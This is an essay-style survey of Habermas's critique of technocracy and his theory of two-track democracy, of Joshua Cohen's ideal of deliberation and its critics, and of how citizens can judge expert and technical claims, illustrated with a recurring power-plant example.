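Habermas developed his criticism of technocracy in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), an essay in honour of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. Marcuse thought that technology reflects what a society's rulers want to do with people and things, so that a free society could build a radically different technology. Habermas disagreed. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas’ Early Social Theory*, traces his answer to the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who saw tools as extensions of the body. Hammers add to the strength of the arm, glasses improve eyesight, and washing machines do work once done by hand. Habermas concluded that technology is a project of the whole human species, and that no ruling class could have invented it for its own purposes.

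The essay divides human activity into work and interaction. Work is choosing effective means to a given end, and a person who breaks its rules fails, as when badly mixed concrete cracks. Interaction is communication between people who want to understand each other and who follow norms they expect each other to respect. Someone who breaks a norm may still get what he wanted, but others can blame him for it. Technical questions belong to work and practical questions to interaction. "Practical" can mislead English readers, because the German *praktisch*, as Voskuhl notes, refers to ethics, politics and the good life, so it is close to the opposite of "expedient".

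Habermas then describes how practical questions disappear from politics. After governments took responsibility for keeping the economy growing, their main task became preventing crises, which looks like a technical problem. Citizens have little to say about technical problems, so governments needed another way to justify their power. Science and technology provided it, because growth seemed to depend on technical progress, and technical progress seemed to follow its own logic. Habermas calls the resulting outlook technocratic consciousness. People who share it judge every policy by its efficiency. If the government presents a new power plant as the cheapest way to meet rising demand, a resident who asks whether the country should use so much more electricity seems to be raising an irrelevant question.

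Habermas considered technocratic consciousness "less ideological" than earlier ideologies but harder to resist. It offers no picture of the good life, as a religion or political creed does, so critics have less to attack. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books highlights his response, which was to distinguish two kinds of rationalization. A society can become more rational by improving its technical control or by removing obstacles to free discussion of its norms, and the first does not guarantee the second. In 1968 Habermas hoped that student protesters might reopen the practical questions, because they were not simply demanding a larger share of the rewards.

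The essay seems right that governments which depend on growth have a motive to present political choices as technical ones, but it exaggerates how well this works. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the plant was never built, so people could evidently still tell a political question from a technical one. Voskuhl adds that Habermas's idea of science was already at least two generations out of date, and that he had little contact with the historians and sociologists who were studying how scientists and engineers actually work.

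### Does Habermas put design beyond criticism?

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks that Habermas conceded too much in his reply to Marcuse. If technology expresses only a general human interest in controlling nature, then it is neutral, and nobody can ask whose interests a particular machine serves. Habermas can criticize technical thinking when it spreads into politics, but he doesn't criticize it within its own sphere. Feenberg replies that designs often "embody normative biases that are taken for granted and placed beyond discussion", and that Habermas's theory excludes criticism that could expose them.

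A power plant can draw water from the river and return it warm, or it can use cooling towers, which cost more but spare the fish. An engineer who picks the cheapest design that meets the safety standard has also decided that anglers downstream will have fewer fish to catch. If the public debates only whether to build the plant, nobody will have justified that decision to the anglers.

Oraldi accepts part of this criticism. He thinks Habermas's main mistake was to treat technology and technical rationality as the same thing, and proposes to separate them. Technique is a procedure for reaching an end, such as knowing how to cook well. Technology consists of the objects and systems that people make, such as windmills and the internet. Particular interests influence how people build these objects, so the objects are not neutral, though the procedure may be. Oraldi finds hints of this view in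 Habermas himself, who wrote in 1968 that "social interests still determine the direction, functions, and pace of technical progress".

Oraldi then borrows from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that some technologies are political in themselves. In the strong version of this claim, a technology requires a certain kind of social organisation, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. In the weak version, it fits one kind better than another. Advocates of solar power have said that it suits democratic control better than large central plants do, although a dictatorship can use solar panels too. Oraldi also points out that people use telephones and social networks to meet and talk, so these technologies do not fit into Habermas's category of work.

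This reply shows that someone who accepts most of Habermas's theory can still criticise designs, but this involves amending the theory and accepting most of what Feenberg wanted. Technique also probably isn't neutral, even when Oraldi separates it from objects. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, is a pure procedure, but if analysts measure benefits by what people would pay, the wishes of rich people count for more. Habermas's distinction between technical and practical questions is still useful for spotting when officials have hidden a political choice, but it is a poor way to decide which questions to leave to engineers.

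### Genetic intervention

Habermas eventually examined one technology closely in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), which concerns the genetic screening and alteration of embryos, particularly the proposal that parents should be free to choose improvements for their children. He thinks citizens with different religions and philosophies will go on disagreeing about whether an embryo has the full rights of a person, so he looks for an argument that does not assume that it does.

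Habermas's argument starts from consent. An embryo cannot consent, but doctors who prevent a terrible disease can reasonably assume that the future person would have agreed. Parents who select for musical talent or height cannot assume this, because the child may want a life in which these traits are useless or a burden. The argument extends the test of agreement in the discourse principle (D) to someone who does not exist yet.

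Habermas distinguishes genetic enhancement from upbringing, which also shapes children without their consent, because a child can argue with her upbringing. A girl whose parents pushed her towards the violin can later tell them they were wrong, and can partly free herself from their expectations. She cannot argue with a genetic programme, which is a fixed result of somebody else's intentions. Habermas fears that a genetically designed person might not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. Discourse depends on people regarding each other as equals, so he thinks widespread genetic enhancement could damage the conditions for moral argument.

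The argument about consent is stronger than the one about self-understanding. Nobody chooses her own genes, and a woman whose parents selected her for musical talent can still become an accountant. Habermas replies that it matters that another person made the choice, but whether this would make people feel less free is an empirical question, and he had no evidence about it. The book also makes it harder to defend the priority he had given to moral questions over ethical ones, because he argues in it that morality depends on an "ethics of the species", a shared view of what kind of beings humans want to be. This supports the critics who deny that moral and ethical questions can be kept apart.

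*The Future of Human Nature* also partly answers Feenberg, because Habermas judges a technology there by how it affects relations between people. But he mainly asks whether to permit the technology, whereas Feenberg asked who decides how to design it.

### System and lifeworld

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas turned the contrast between work and interaction from his early essays into a theory of whole societies. The lifeworld is the shared background knowledge that lets people understand each other, together with the areas of life, such as families and civic associations, where they coordinate mostly by talking. The system consists of the economy and the state bureaucracy, which coordinate people through money and power. For example, a farmer in Spain and a shopper in Hamburg need to agree only on the price of a lemon. Habermas thinks coordinating this way saves a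 great deal of effort, and that no modern society could manage without it.

Problems arise when money and power take over activities that depend on mutual understanding, which Habermas calls the colonization of the lifeworld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hospitals that turn away patients who can't pay, and whose staff feel no qualms because they see this as an ordinary business transaction.

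Habermas described markets and administration as largely "norm-free". The sociologist Hans Joas objects that every area of life contains many kinds of action. His objection seems clearly right, since civil servants argue about fairness and managers make promises they mean to keep. Describing administration as largely norm-free also created a problem for Habermas's later theory of democracy, in which public reasons are supposed to guide the administration.

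### From public debate to law and administration

Habermas's theory has two tracks. The informal track is the public sphere, the open network of media, associations and conversation in which public opinion forms. He calls it "wild" because nobody controls who takes part or what they talk about. The formal track consists of parliaments, courts and agencies, which follow fixed procedures and make binding decisions.

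An issue usually starts as a problem in people's lives. For example, people living near a reactor worry about leaks. A few scientists, campaigners or local associations turn the worry into a public claim, and journalists bring it to a wider audience. Habermas observes in *Between Facts and Norms* that the state and large organisations hardly ever raised the great issues of the preceding decades first. Intellectuals, concerned citizens and dissenting professionals did, often against strong resistance. His examples include the arms race, the risks of nuclear power and genetic research, and damage to the environment.

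At this stage the campaigners have influence but cannot make binding decisions. Their arguments have to pass through what Habermas calls sluices, above all elections and parliamentary debate. Legislators test the arguments, consider them alongside other interests, and might pass a law that requires independent inspections of reactors. The law gives an agency the authority to inspect and limits its powers. Citizens then judge the results, and their criticism affects the next election.

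Habermas's term communicative power draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that power arises when people form shared convictions in free discussion and act on them together. Administrative power is the state's ability to give orders and enforce them. Law acts as the "transformer" between the two. Citizens besiege the political system with arguments "without, however, intending to conquer it", because a scattered public cannot draft statutes or run an inspection agency.

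Habermas accepts that, most of the time, officials and parties set the agenda and follow their routines. Outsiders can reverse this direction of influence when a sense of crisis has mobilised the public. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public*, Habermas (2022) also rejects the idea that he pictures democracy as a friendly university seminar. He argues that people who care about being right will contradict each other, and that they need to agree in advance only on the principles of the constitution.

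The political theorist William Scheuerman doubts that a route from public opinion to the administration exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that Habermas had described administration as more or less norm-free activity, and it is hard to see how reasons could steer it. Habermas also gives no detail about where or how communicative power turns into administrative power. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and denied that public reasons steer political decisions at all.

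The charge of inconsistency is easier to answer. If Joas is right that officials respond to reasons as well as orders, Habermas can drop the claim that administration is norm-free with little loss. The lack of detail is more serious, especially for technology. Suppose the law requires radiation from the reactor to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The agency still has to choose a number, and in doing so it decides how much a reduction in risk is worth. Parliament never debated that number, and few voters have heard of it.

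Habermas recognised this difficulty in *Between Facts and Norms*, where he says that agencies making such choices need extra sources of legitimacy and suggests hearings, ombudspersons and a role for the people affected. In 2022 he advised readers to study the part of the constitution that organises the state and "read it like a flow chart". The chart shows public opinion passing through elections into party politics, legislation, courts and administration, with lobbyists applying pressure in every channel. Scheuerman's objection still largely stands, because these passages identify the channels but do not explain what makes an agency listen at a hearing, or what would count as evidence that it had.

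Habermas's rough test of whether the arrangement works is that citizens must be able to recognise a connection between how they vote and what the government does. He thinks many Americans approved of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 because they had not seen such a connection for decades. He also describes a vicious circle in which poorer citizens see no improvement in their lives and stop voting, and parties then neglect them because they expect no votes in return. Two-track democracy therefore needs a fair degree of social equality, which deliberation alone does not produce.

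### Digital platforms and the public sphere

Habermas made his name with *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), which describes how readers in the coffee houses and salons of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries learned to criticise novels and then used the same skills to criticise governments. Almost all of them were educated men with property, but they accepted in principle that anyone might join and that arguments counted for more than rank. The book then describes the public sphere's decline in the twentieth century, when parties, companies and interest groups learned to manage opinion through public relations. Habermas later conceded that he had neglected the publics that workers and other excluded groups formed for themselves, and that he had probably been too pessimistic about the early consumer society.

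The two-track model needs media that can turn many voices into a few competing public opinions. Habermas (2006) held that the media can do this only if they are independent of the powerful interests around them, and if there is feedback between informed debate among elites and a civil society that responds to it.

In 2022 he argued that digital platforms threaten this function. Printing made everyone a potential reader, he says, and the internet makes everyone a potential author. He welcomes part of this change, citing the women in Belarus who organised protests against the dictator Lukashenko. But most people took centuries to learn to read, and he thinks people also need time to learn to be authors. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have removed the editors who used to check what reached the public, without replacing them.

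Habermas argues that platforms damage the public sphere in several ways. They earn money from users' data and advertising, which takes income from newspapers, so newspapers cut staff and compete for attention with more entertainment. Users can also gather in groups where they confirm each other's opinions and keep critics out. He calls these groups semi-public, because anyone may be reading but people write as they once did in private letters. He worries most that, from inside such a group, the national newspapers and broadcasters that were supposed to bring the same issues to everyone begin to look like one more faction. People may then stop expecting that anyone could settle a factual dispute in front of the whole public. Habermas considers this worse than the amount of false news, because people without that expectation can no longer identify false news as false.

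His evidence is mostly about which media people use. In a long-running German survey, the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60 per cent in 2005 to 22 per cent in 2020, and from 40 to 6 per cent among people aged 14 to 29. The average reader spent 38 minutes a day on newspapers alone in 1980, but only 15 minutes on newspapers and magazines together in 2020. Across the European Union, daily use of social media rose from 18 per cent in 2010 to about 48 per cent in 2019. Yet in the same 2019 survey, 77 per cent of people named television as a main source of national political news, and only 20 per cent named social media.

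People read much less print, but these figures do not show that they reason worse. Habermas says the data to test his hypothesis about semi-public groups do not exist yet. He also thinks political decline has deeper causes, including rising inequality and governments losing much of their control over global markets. Someone who has felt ignored for decades might well distrust newspapers without ever having used Facebook. His account of platforms is a plausible hypothesis about one cause among several. The television figures suggest that most Europeans still shared a common source of political news, at least in 2019.

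Habermas wants platforms to be liable for false content that they distribute, even though they neither write nor edit it, much as newspapers and broadcasters have to correct false reports. He thinks competition law is the wrong tool because it treats information as an ordinary product. He considers it "a constitutional imperative" to maintain media that include everyone and support deliberation. But a company that is liable for its users' posts has a strong incentive to delete whatever looks risky. In the 1970s, that might well have included dissenting scientists' warnings about nuclear power. Habermas's own model depends on people like them to raise new issues.

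## What does Cohen's ideal of deliberation require?

Habermas leaves binding decisions to parliaments, courts and agencies, while the wider public tries to influence them from outside. Joshua Cohen starts from the decision and asks how people would have to reason with one another for it to have a rightful claim on all of them, including those who argued against it. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Cohen (1989) answered with a model of free and equal citizens deliberating together. He spent much of the next decade defending it and looking for institutions that could come close to it.

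### Why fairness is not enough

Cohen begins with three things that Rawls expected of a just democracy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Citizens debate the common good instead of only pressing their own group's claims. They have visibly equal political standing, so wealth does not buy influence. Taking part in politics strengthens their self-respect and sense of justice.

Rawls explained these features through his idea of society as a fair system of cooperation. Cohen accepts the features but doubts that they follow from fairness. Suppose the farmers, the anglers and the energy company in the river valley each send a negotiator, with equal budgets and equal votes, and trade concessions until everyone signs. The deal is fair by most ordinary standards, even though nobody has mentioned the common good. Rawls can object that such bargaining tends to produce unjust laws. But then deliberation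 is valuable only as a means to just laws, and the case for it depends on a prediction about results.

Cohen thinks the three features belong to a separate ideal of how people should conduct their public affairs. Under this ideal, citizens justify the terms of their association through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (Cohen, quoted by Peter in *Deliberative democracy*). A follower of Rawls might answer that fairness between persons already forbids imposing terms on someone without a justification she could accept. That seems right, but fairness in this sense already includes Cohen's ideal.

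### The association and its procedure

Cohen first describes the kind of group that could live by this ideal. It has five features:

1. The association is independent, and its members expect it to last.
2. Members agree that the right terms for living together either make deliberation possible or result from it, and they all know that they agree on this.
3. They have different aims and convictions, and nobody regards one set of these as compulsory.
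4. They want to see how deliberation led to each decision, so they prefer institutions that keep the connection visible.
5. They regard one another as able to exchange reasons and to act on the outcome.

Modern governments already struggle to meet the demand for a visible connection between public deliberation and decisions, since few citizens could trace a regulator's radiation limit back to any public argument.

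These people use the ideal deliberative procedure to test whether a decision is legitimate. A decision passes if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals, and Cohen explains what each part of that phrase requires.

Participants deliberate freely when nothing binds them in advance except the conditions that make deliberation possible. They may draw arguments from scripture or custom, but they cannot treat either as settling a question. Participants must also be willing to act on the result because they reached it by deliberating. A resident who plans to sabotage the plant if she loses the argument does not meet this condition.

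Deliberation is reasoned when people state their reasons for making, supporting or criticising a proposal, and expect those reasons to determine whether the group accepts it. The group can therefore reject a proposal because its supporters defended it badly, even if a good defence was possible.

Cohen's ideal requires both formal and substantive equality. Equality is formal when the rules let anyone able to deliberate put items on the agenda, propose solutions, offer reasons and have an equal voice in the decision. It is substantive when the existing distribution of money and power does not affect people's chances to contribute. Participants are also not bound by existing rights, except those that deliberation among equals requires. The energy company cannot end the discussion by pointing out that it owns the riverbank, because citizens may ask whether its property rights should extend that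 far. No actual meeting is like this. In a later passage, which a reader quotes at Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen says that his procedure, like Habermas's ideal, has inequalities of power "stipulated away".

Finally, participants aim for consensus by looking for reasons that would persuade everyone committed to deciding in this way. Cohen concedes that even ideal conditions offer "no promise that consensual reasons will be forthcoming". If participants find none, they vote under some form of majority rule. He thinks this still differs from aggregation, because people who have looked for reasons others could accept will vote differently from people who have considered only their own wishes.

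Cohen says little in 1989 about why the outvoted should accept the result. He returned to the question in "Directly-Deliberative Polyarchy" (1997), written with the legal scholar Charles Sabel. Cohen and Sabel imagine a debate in which everyone offers considerations that the others regard as relevant, and people disagree only about how much weight each should have. The minority, they argue, "can scarcely contest the fundamental legitimacy of the decision", because the others showed them respect in their arguments as well as through the procedure. This is persuasive for a single vote, but less so if the households downstream lose over the plant, then the waste store, then the power line, each time because the majority gives a little more weight to cheap electricity.

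### Why "I prefer it" is not a reason for others

Someone who wants the plant needs to offer a reason that also counts for people with different wishes, for instance that the local hospital loses power every winter. She may think her own wish is a good enough reason to propose the plant, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree.

Cohen thinks that having to justify proposals to other citizens makes people more committed to settling matters by argument, and so less likely to misrepresent what they want. They may also give up aims they cannot defend. His example is the desire to be wealthier come what may. Nobody can offer that desire to other citizens as a reason for a tax law, so a person who keeps having to justify tax laws may come to want only as much wealth as others would find acceptable. Cohen adds that people must expect the deliberation to settle what happens. If they can protect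 their wealth by other means, such as moving it abroad, they have little incentive to revise their aims.

This is a psychological prediction, and there is little evidence for it. The deliberative polls that List and colleagues studied did not measure whether selfish aims had weakened. They also did not meet Cohen's condition, because participants knew that their conclusions would rarely bind anyone. The point about justification does not depend on the prediction, because "I prefer it" is a poor reason to give someone else even if recognizing this never makes anyone less selfish.

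### Four charges

One of the four objections Cohen considers is that the ideal is sectarian because it assumes the best life is that of an active citizen, which a monk or a devoted violinist might reject. Cohen answers that the ideal describes how to justify political power, and that people can accept it even if they find politics tedious. This seems right, though the ideal is not neutral in its effects. A community that forbids questioning its elders would find it hard to raise its members to deliberate as Cohen describes.

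The charge of incoherence comes from Riker, who held that majority voting often reveals no definite popular will. Cohen replies that participants in his ideal try to reach agreement and may change their minds, so it doesn't equate the popular will with a count of fixed preferences. But he needs voting as a fallback, so Riker's point that the winner may depend on the voting method still applies. Participants could deliberate about the method before anyone knows whom it will favour.

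One objection is that deliberative democracy is unjust because a majority might deliberate properly and then silence its opponents. Cohen answers that freedom of expression is part of the framework for deliberation, because citizens discover what serves the common good by discussing it and cannot do so if some views are missing. This argument protects political debate well, but it is much less clear that it protects private worship, which a majority could ban without excluding anyone from the debate.

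The last objection is that the ideal is irrelevant because it appears to suit a small city and not a country of millions. Cohen looks to publicly funded political parties rather than a national assembly, which he doubts would deliberate well. The Athenian assembly often had about 5,000 people in it, and if each spoke for one minute, a meeting would last more than 83 hours. A party has to say how its energy policy fits with its plans for schools and taxes, whereas a group that campaigns on a single issue can ignore everything else. Public money also makes a party less dependent on rich donors. Even with public funding, however, parties exist to win elections, and this can hinder deliberation within them because a candidate who admits that her opponent has a good point may lose votes.

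### From acceptable reasons to rights

The gap over religious freedom is part of a wider problem that Cohen (1996) tried to solve in *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy*. Peter reconstructs the argument in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*. If democratic procedures are enough to make a law legitimate, then a racist law is legitimate whenever a majority follows those procedures to pass it. If they are not enough, values from some other source have to limit the majority, and the democratic authority of those values is unclear.

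Cohen responds by building the values into the procedure. In deliberation, people must offer reasons that others can accept as free and equal citizens, given that reasonable people hold different religious and philosophical views. Supporters of the racist law have no such reason to give the people it targets. The law is therefore illegitimate by democracy's own standard, and no outside guardian is needed to rule it out. Cohen derives three principles from the demand for acceptable reasons.

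Cohen's principle of deliberative inclusion requires citizens to justify their proposals to everyone, and he uses it to defend religious liberty. A believer regards some acts as duties that outweigh almost anything else. Other citizens may think she is mistaken, but they can recognise that a reasonable person might hold her belief and that it makes very stringent demands on her. If they ban her worship, they have to offer a reason that she could accept as strong enough to override those demands. Ordinary reasons, such as tidiness or the majority's discomfort, are not strong enough. If citizens impose the ban anyway, they fail to treat her as an equal member of the public to whom they owe justification.

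The argument covers more than political speech and seems stronger than the one Cohen gave in 1989. It would probably protect access to the bank for the minority who worship there and regard the river as sacred, against a plan that merely saved the company some money. It would not let them insist that everyone else treat the river as holy. The case is harder if any plant would make their rites impossible, because citizens then have to compare a religious duty with a public need, and the principle provides no method for doing so.

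The principle of the common good requires a policy to benefit everyone it governs. A citizen has good reason to reject arrangements that ignore her interests. Since she counts as an equal, others must also justify to her any inequality that leaves her with less.

The principle of participation secures rights to vote, speak, form associations and hold office, as well as "equal opportunities for effective influence". Part of Cohen's argument for it resembles his argument about religion. Many philosophies of life give people strong reasons to help shape their society. Some people see civic activity as part of a good life, while others see pursuing justice as a religious duty. Excluding these people would dismiss reasons that matter greatly to them.

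Peter thinks that this last principle brings the original problem back. Political equality could mean that everyone has the same general resources, such as legal rights and access to information, which she calls the weak criterion. It could also mean that everyone can actually use those resources, which is the strong criterion. Suppose every resident receives the plant's safety report and a right to speak, but some can't follow the report and others work nights. The weak criterion would count them as equals even though they can't take part as equals. The strong criterion would require tutoring, transport or paid leave. But people disagree about which of these abilities matter and how much to spend on them, and the strong criterion would settle those disputes before deliberation began. Peter thinks either choice damages legitimacy, but she leans towards the weak criterion.

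Cohen could answer that citizens may revise the standard over time. A town might begin with open meetings, then provide transport after learning who had stayed away. But people who cannot take part effectively are the least able to persuade others that they cannot. His solution still rules out the racist law, which is wrong on any plausible reading of equality. It is less helpful for deciding what a government owes to citizens who have the right to speak but lack the time or knowledge to use it.

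### Cohen's criticism of Habermas

Cohen and Habermas both want citizens to govern themselves by their common reason. In *Reflections on Habermas on Democracy* (1999), Cohen disagrees with Habermas about where individual rights come from, what reason contributes to politics, and how much democracy is feasible.

Cohen thinks Habermas's discourse principle (D) is too thin to yield a right to equal liberty. His own argument for religious freedom depends on a fuller account of public reason than Habermas offers. In Cohen's account, citizens see each other as free and equal and look for reasons that people with different philosophies could accept.

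Cohen's position seems more secure here, because he openly states the moral premise that critics accused Habermas of assuming without acknowledgement. However, Cohen and Sabel hold that claims denying someone's standing as a free and equal citizen "do not count as reasons at all". A person who makes such claims will want to know why, and Cohen has no equivalent of Habermas's attempt to show that she contradicts herself by arguing. Habermas could also object, as he did to Rawls, that the philosopher has settled too much before citizens deliberate.

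Cohen is more ambitious than Habermas about what is feasible. Habermas describes citizens as laying siege to the state. Cohen and Sabel regard this as a defensive protest, and think that in some areas citizens could solve public problems themselves.

### Local bodies that must compare results

Cohen and Sabel call their proposal directly-deliberative polyarchy. "Polyarchy" is the political scientist Robert Dahl's word for a system with free elections, universal suffrage, basic political rights and varied sources of information. Cohen and Sabel keep these features and add local bodies in which the people who use or provide a public service decide how to run it by exchanging reasons. Their examples of developments in this direction include schools that parents and teachers help to govern, and community policing, in which officers keep to one beat and regularly discuss its problems with residents.

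A single neighbourhood can't discover every promising solution, so each local body has to compare its methods and results with those of similar bodies elsewhere, a practice known as benchmarking. If a school in a comparable district teaches more of its pupils to read, parents and teachers at the local school must either learn from it or explain why its success is not genuine or does not apply to them. Ordinary federalism also leaves some decisions to local units, but it does not oblige them to pool what they learn.

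The familiar institutions remain, with different work to do.

| Institution | Its task under directly-deliberative polyarchy |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Opens a policy area to local bodies, sets general goals, provides money and reviews the results at intervals |
| Administrative agency | Helps local bodies find others with similar problems and learn what they have tried |
| Constitutional court | Requires local bodies to consider basic rights and other relevant reasons expressly when they decide |

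Cohen and Sabel insist that the local bodies must actually deliberate. It would not be enough for a court to confirm afterwards that somebody could have given good reasons for a decision. They argue that bargaining rarely happens to produce a result people can justify, and that giving reasons shows respect and brings out information. This requirement is stricter than the 1989 test, under which it was enough that people *could* have agreed.

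The scheme is best suited to cases where sites are numerous and scattered, differ from one another, change quickly and have problems with several connected causes. Workplace safety meets the first condition, since no central inspectorate can visit every workplace. A nuclear reactor meets hardly any of them. It is one large site with a fairly stable design, and an accident would harm people far beyond the town, so a national regulator with uniform standards looks like the better choice.

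Critics of local democracy worry that it lets local majorities mistreat minorities. Cohen and Sabel answer that local bodies must strictly protect basic rights, and that courts should enforce this. But they also want courts to avoid, as far as possible, replacing local decisions with their own, and a hostile majority could learn to cite the right considerations without taking them seriously. Benchmarking might expose such a majority if the comparisons include separate results for the minority.

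It is also difficult to decide who should take part. Open meetings where every affected person has one vote would serve political equality, but good deliberation may require seats for organisations with special knowledge. Cohen and Sabel leave this balance to be decided case by case. They call their whole approach conjectural, and it rests on the assumption that people broadly agree about which problems are urgent and prefer many possible solutions to the status quo. This is plausible for a failing school but less so for a technology that half the public doesn't want.

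### Whose speech sounds reasonable?

The American political scientist Lynn Sanders attacked the ideal in "Against Deliberation" (1997). She drew on research into American juries, where men tended to talk more than women, and jurors tended to choose men of higher social status to lead them. She worried that listeners judge an argument partly by who makes it, so demands for calm, general and reasonable speech favour people who already sound authoritative. She proposed giving a place to testimony, in which people tell their own stories without first having to show that these serve a common purpose.

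Iris Marion Young made a related case in a chapter that follows Cohen's 1996 essay in the same volume. She argued that theorists of deliberation had mistaken the manners of parliaments, courts and universities for reason itself. In her view, three other kinds of communication help people understand each other across differences. Greeting acknowledges the other person before any argument begins. Rhetoric fits a message to its audience and makes the audience care about it. Storytelling conveys what a situation is like to someone who has never been in it. An angler who minds losing one stretch of bank could explain why by describing the mornings she fished there with her father.

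Cohen and Sabel reply to their critics that people who are required to give reasons may say other things as well, and that reasons need not be deductions from general principles. In a discussion of a local problem, a relevant reason is anything others recognise as bearing on it, including a story or an ironic "yeah, yeah" at the latest implausible plan. They accept that talkative people may still crowd out shy ones, but think organisers can correct this by encouraging everybody to contribute.

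This largely answers Young, whose three kinds of communication all fit within such a discussion. It answers Sanders less well, because people at a meeting can welcome every style of speech and still believe the confident engineer over the nervous tenant, who may never learn why. Cohen and Sabel say that the risk of failure is no argument against trying to improve deliberation. They are right, but the meeting's decisions bind the tenant before deliberation improves. A vote counts the same however the voter speaks, an advantage that deliberative democrats sometimes underrate. Cohen's principles include equally weighted votes, which preserve some of this protection, but only at the final stage, after discussion has shaped the options.

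### Consensus and conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the aim of consensus itself. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every agreement excludes some possibilities, and that power, as well as reason, determines which. Calling the agreement rational hides this exclusion and makes those who still object look unreasonable. With no respectable way to oppose the consensus, they may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. Mouffe wants democracy to make room for passionate conflict between adversaries, meaning people who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

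Part of this criticism does not apply to Cohen, who treats consensus as something to aim for and expects deliberation to end in a vote, after which the losers may go on arguing. Mouffe also limits who can take part. Her adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality, even though they interpret these differently, and someone who rejects both is outside her democratic contest much as he is outside Cohen's deliberation. Cohen and Sabel make a similar point in reply to critics who see politics as dominated by deep disagreement. They say that where democracy has no organised rival, people who differ over religion and morality can still accept the importance of arguing on common ground.

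Her warning applies more to how people pursue consensus in practice. Suppose the chair of the town meeting wants to report agreement to the ministry. People who still object come under pressure to stop, and their silence then passes for consent. Cohen's conditions forbid this pressure, since only reasons are supposed to move anyone, but an observer can't easily tell whether someone was convinced or just got tired of objecting. Outsiders have a better chance of telling if the group publishes its votes and dissenting opinions.

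### Is there room for self-interest?

If people must defend proposals by appeal to the common good, they may feel unable to say what they themselves stand to lose. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge has long argued against this requirement, because talk of what "we" want can hide a conflict and tends to favour people used to speaking for everyone. In "The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy" (2010), she and her co-authors, among them Estlund and Manin, argue that deliberation should include self-interest within limits of fairness and mutual respect. They also count some forms of negotiation as deliberative, as long as nobody uses threats or other coercive power.

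The most useful of these is integrative negotiation, in which people look at the interests behind each other's demands to find a solution that doesn't require either side to give up much. For example, the company may insist on drawing river water and the anglers may insist that it stop. If the anglers mostly care about the weeks when fish spawn, and the company could schedule its maintenance for those weeks, both can get nearly everything they want. They would never find this out if each spoke only about the public interest.

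Cohen can accept most of this. He rejects "I prefer it" as a sufficient reason, but "I would lose my home" is a reason others can recognise, since anyone would count such a loss against a plan. His common good principle also requires people to say how a policy would affect them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it serves everyone. The remaining disagreement is about conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the division of the plant's tax revenue between two towns. Mansbridge and her co-authors would let the towns negotiate on fair terms and call the result legitimate. On Cohen's view, the towns also owe each other a reason for their shares other than "this was the most we could get".

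## Can ordinary citizens judge technical questions?

In Cohen's account, citizens accept or reject a proposal based on the reasons people give for it. When the reason is that a reactor's containment will hold, or that an AI model cannot help anyone build a weapon, most citizens cannot tell whether it is a good one. They can defer to experts, but then the experts seem to be making the decision.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

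The American philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and refined it in a 2012 essay. Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and each has an equal say. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve those aims. Citizens would have to master economics, sociology and engineering to choose the means well, which few could do alongside a job. Choosing aims requires an understanding of their own interests and other people's, which Christiano thinks ordinary people can manage.

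This resembles the decisionist model that Habermas criticised, with voters in place of the minister, except that Christiano expects citizens to reason together about their aims. It also makes experts hard to control, because citizens who can't judge the means can't easily tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims they were given. Christiano relies on a chain of people whose knowledge overlaps. A reactor physicist can explain herself to an engineer at the ministry, the engineer to a legislator's adviser, and the adviser to the legislator, while parties, unions and journalists do the same for voters. Nobody in the chain understands everything, but each person can catch some of the next person's mistakes. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) also rejects what he calls the crude Downsian model of citizenship, after the economist Anthony Downs, in which people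 stay ignorant because information takes time and effort to get and one vote hardly ever changes the result. People learn a good deal about politics without setting out to, for instance at work, though they learn much more in some jobs than in others.

Having citizens set the aims and experts establish the facts is attractive because it gives both groups work they can do. But Habermas's objection to decisionism applies here too, since people often revise their aims when they learn what achieving them would require. A more serious difficulty is that experts also make value judgements when they establish the facts.

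### Values inside the evidence

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid value judgments in their work. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that the chain reaction would not run out of control, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

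Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists could keep values out by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and letting others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent. This reply is weak, because a person can be 3 per cent confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that the scientist's proper task is to assign probabilities.

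But advisers are in a harder position than Jeffrey's scientist. Katie Steele concludes in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* that people who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of how they have to report their results. For example, the United Nations' climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90. A scientist who can say only that the probability is somewhere around 90 per cent has to choose between the two terms, and she has to consider whether it would be worse to alarm people too much or too little.

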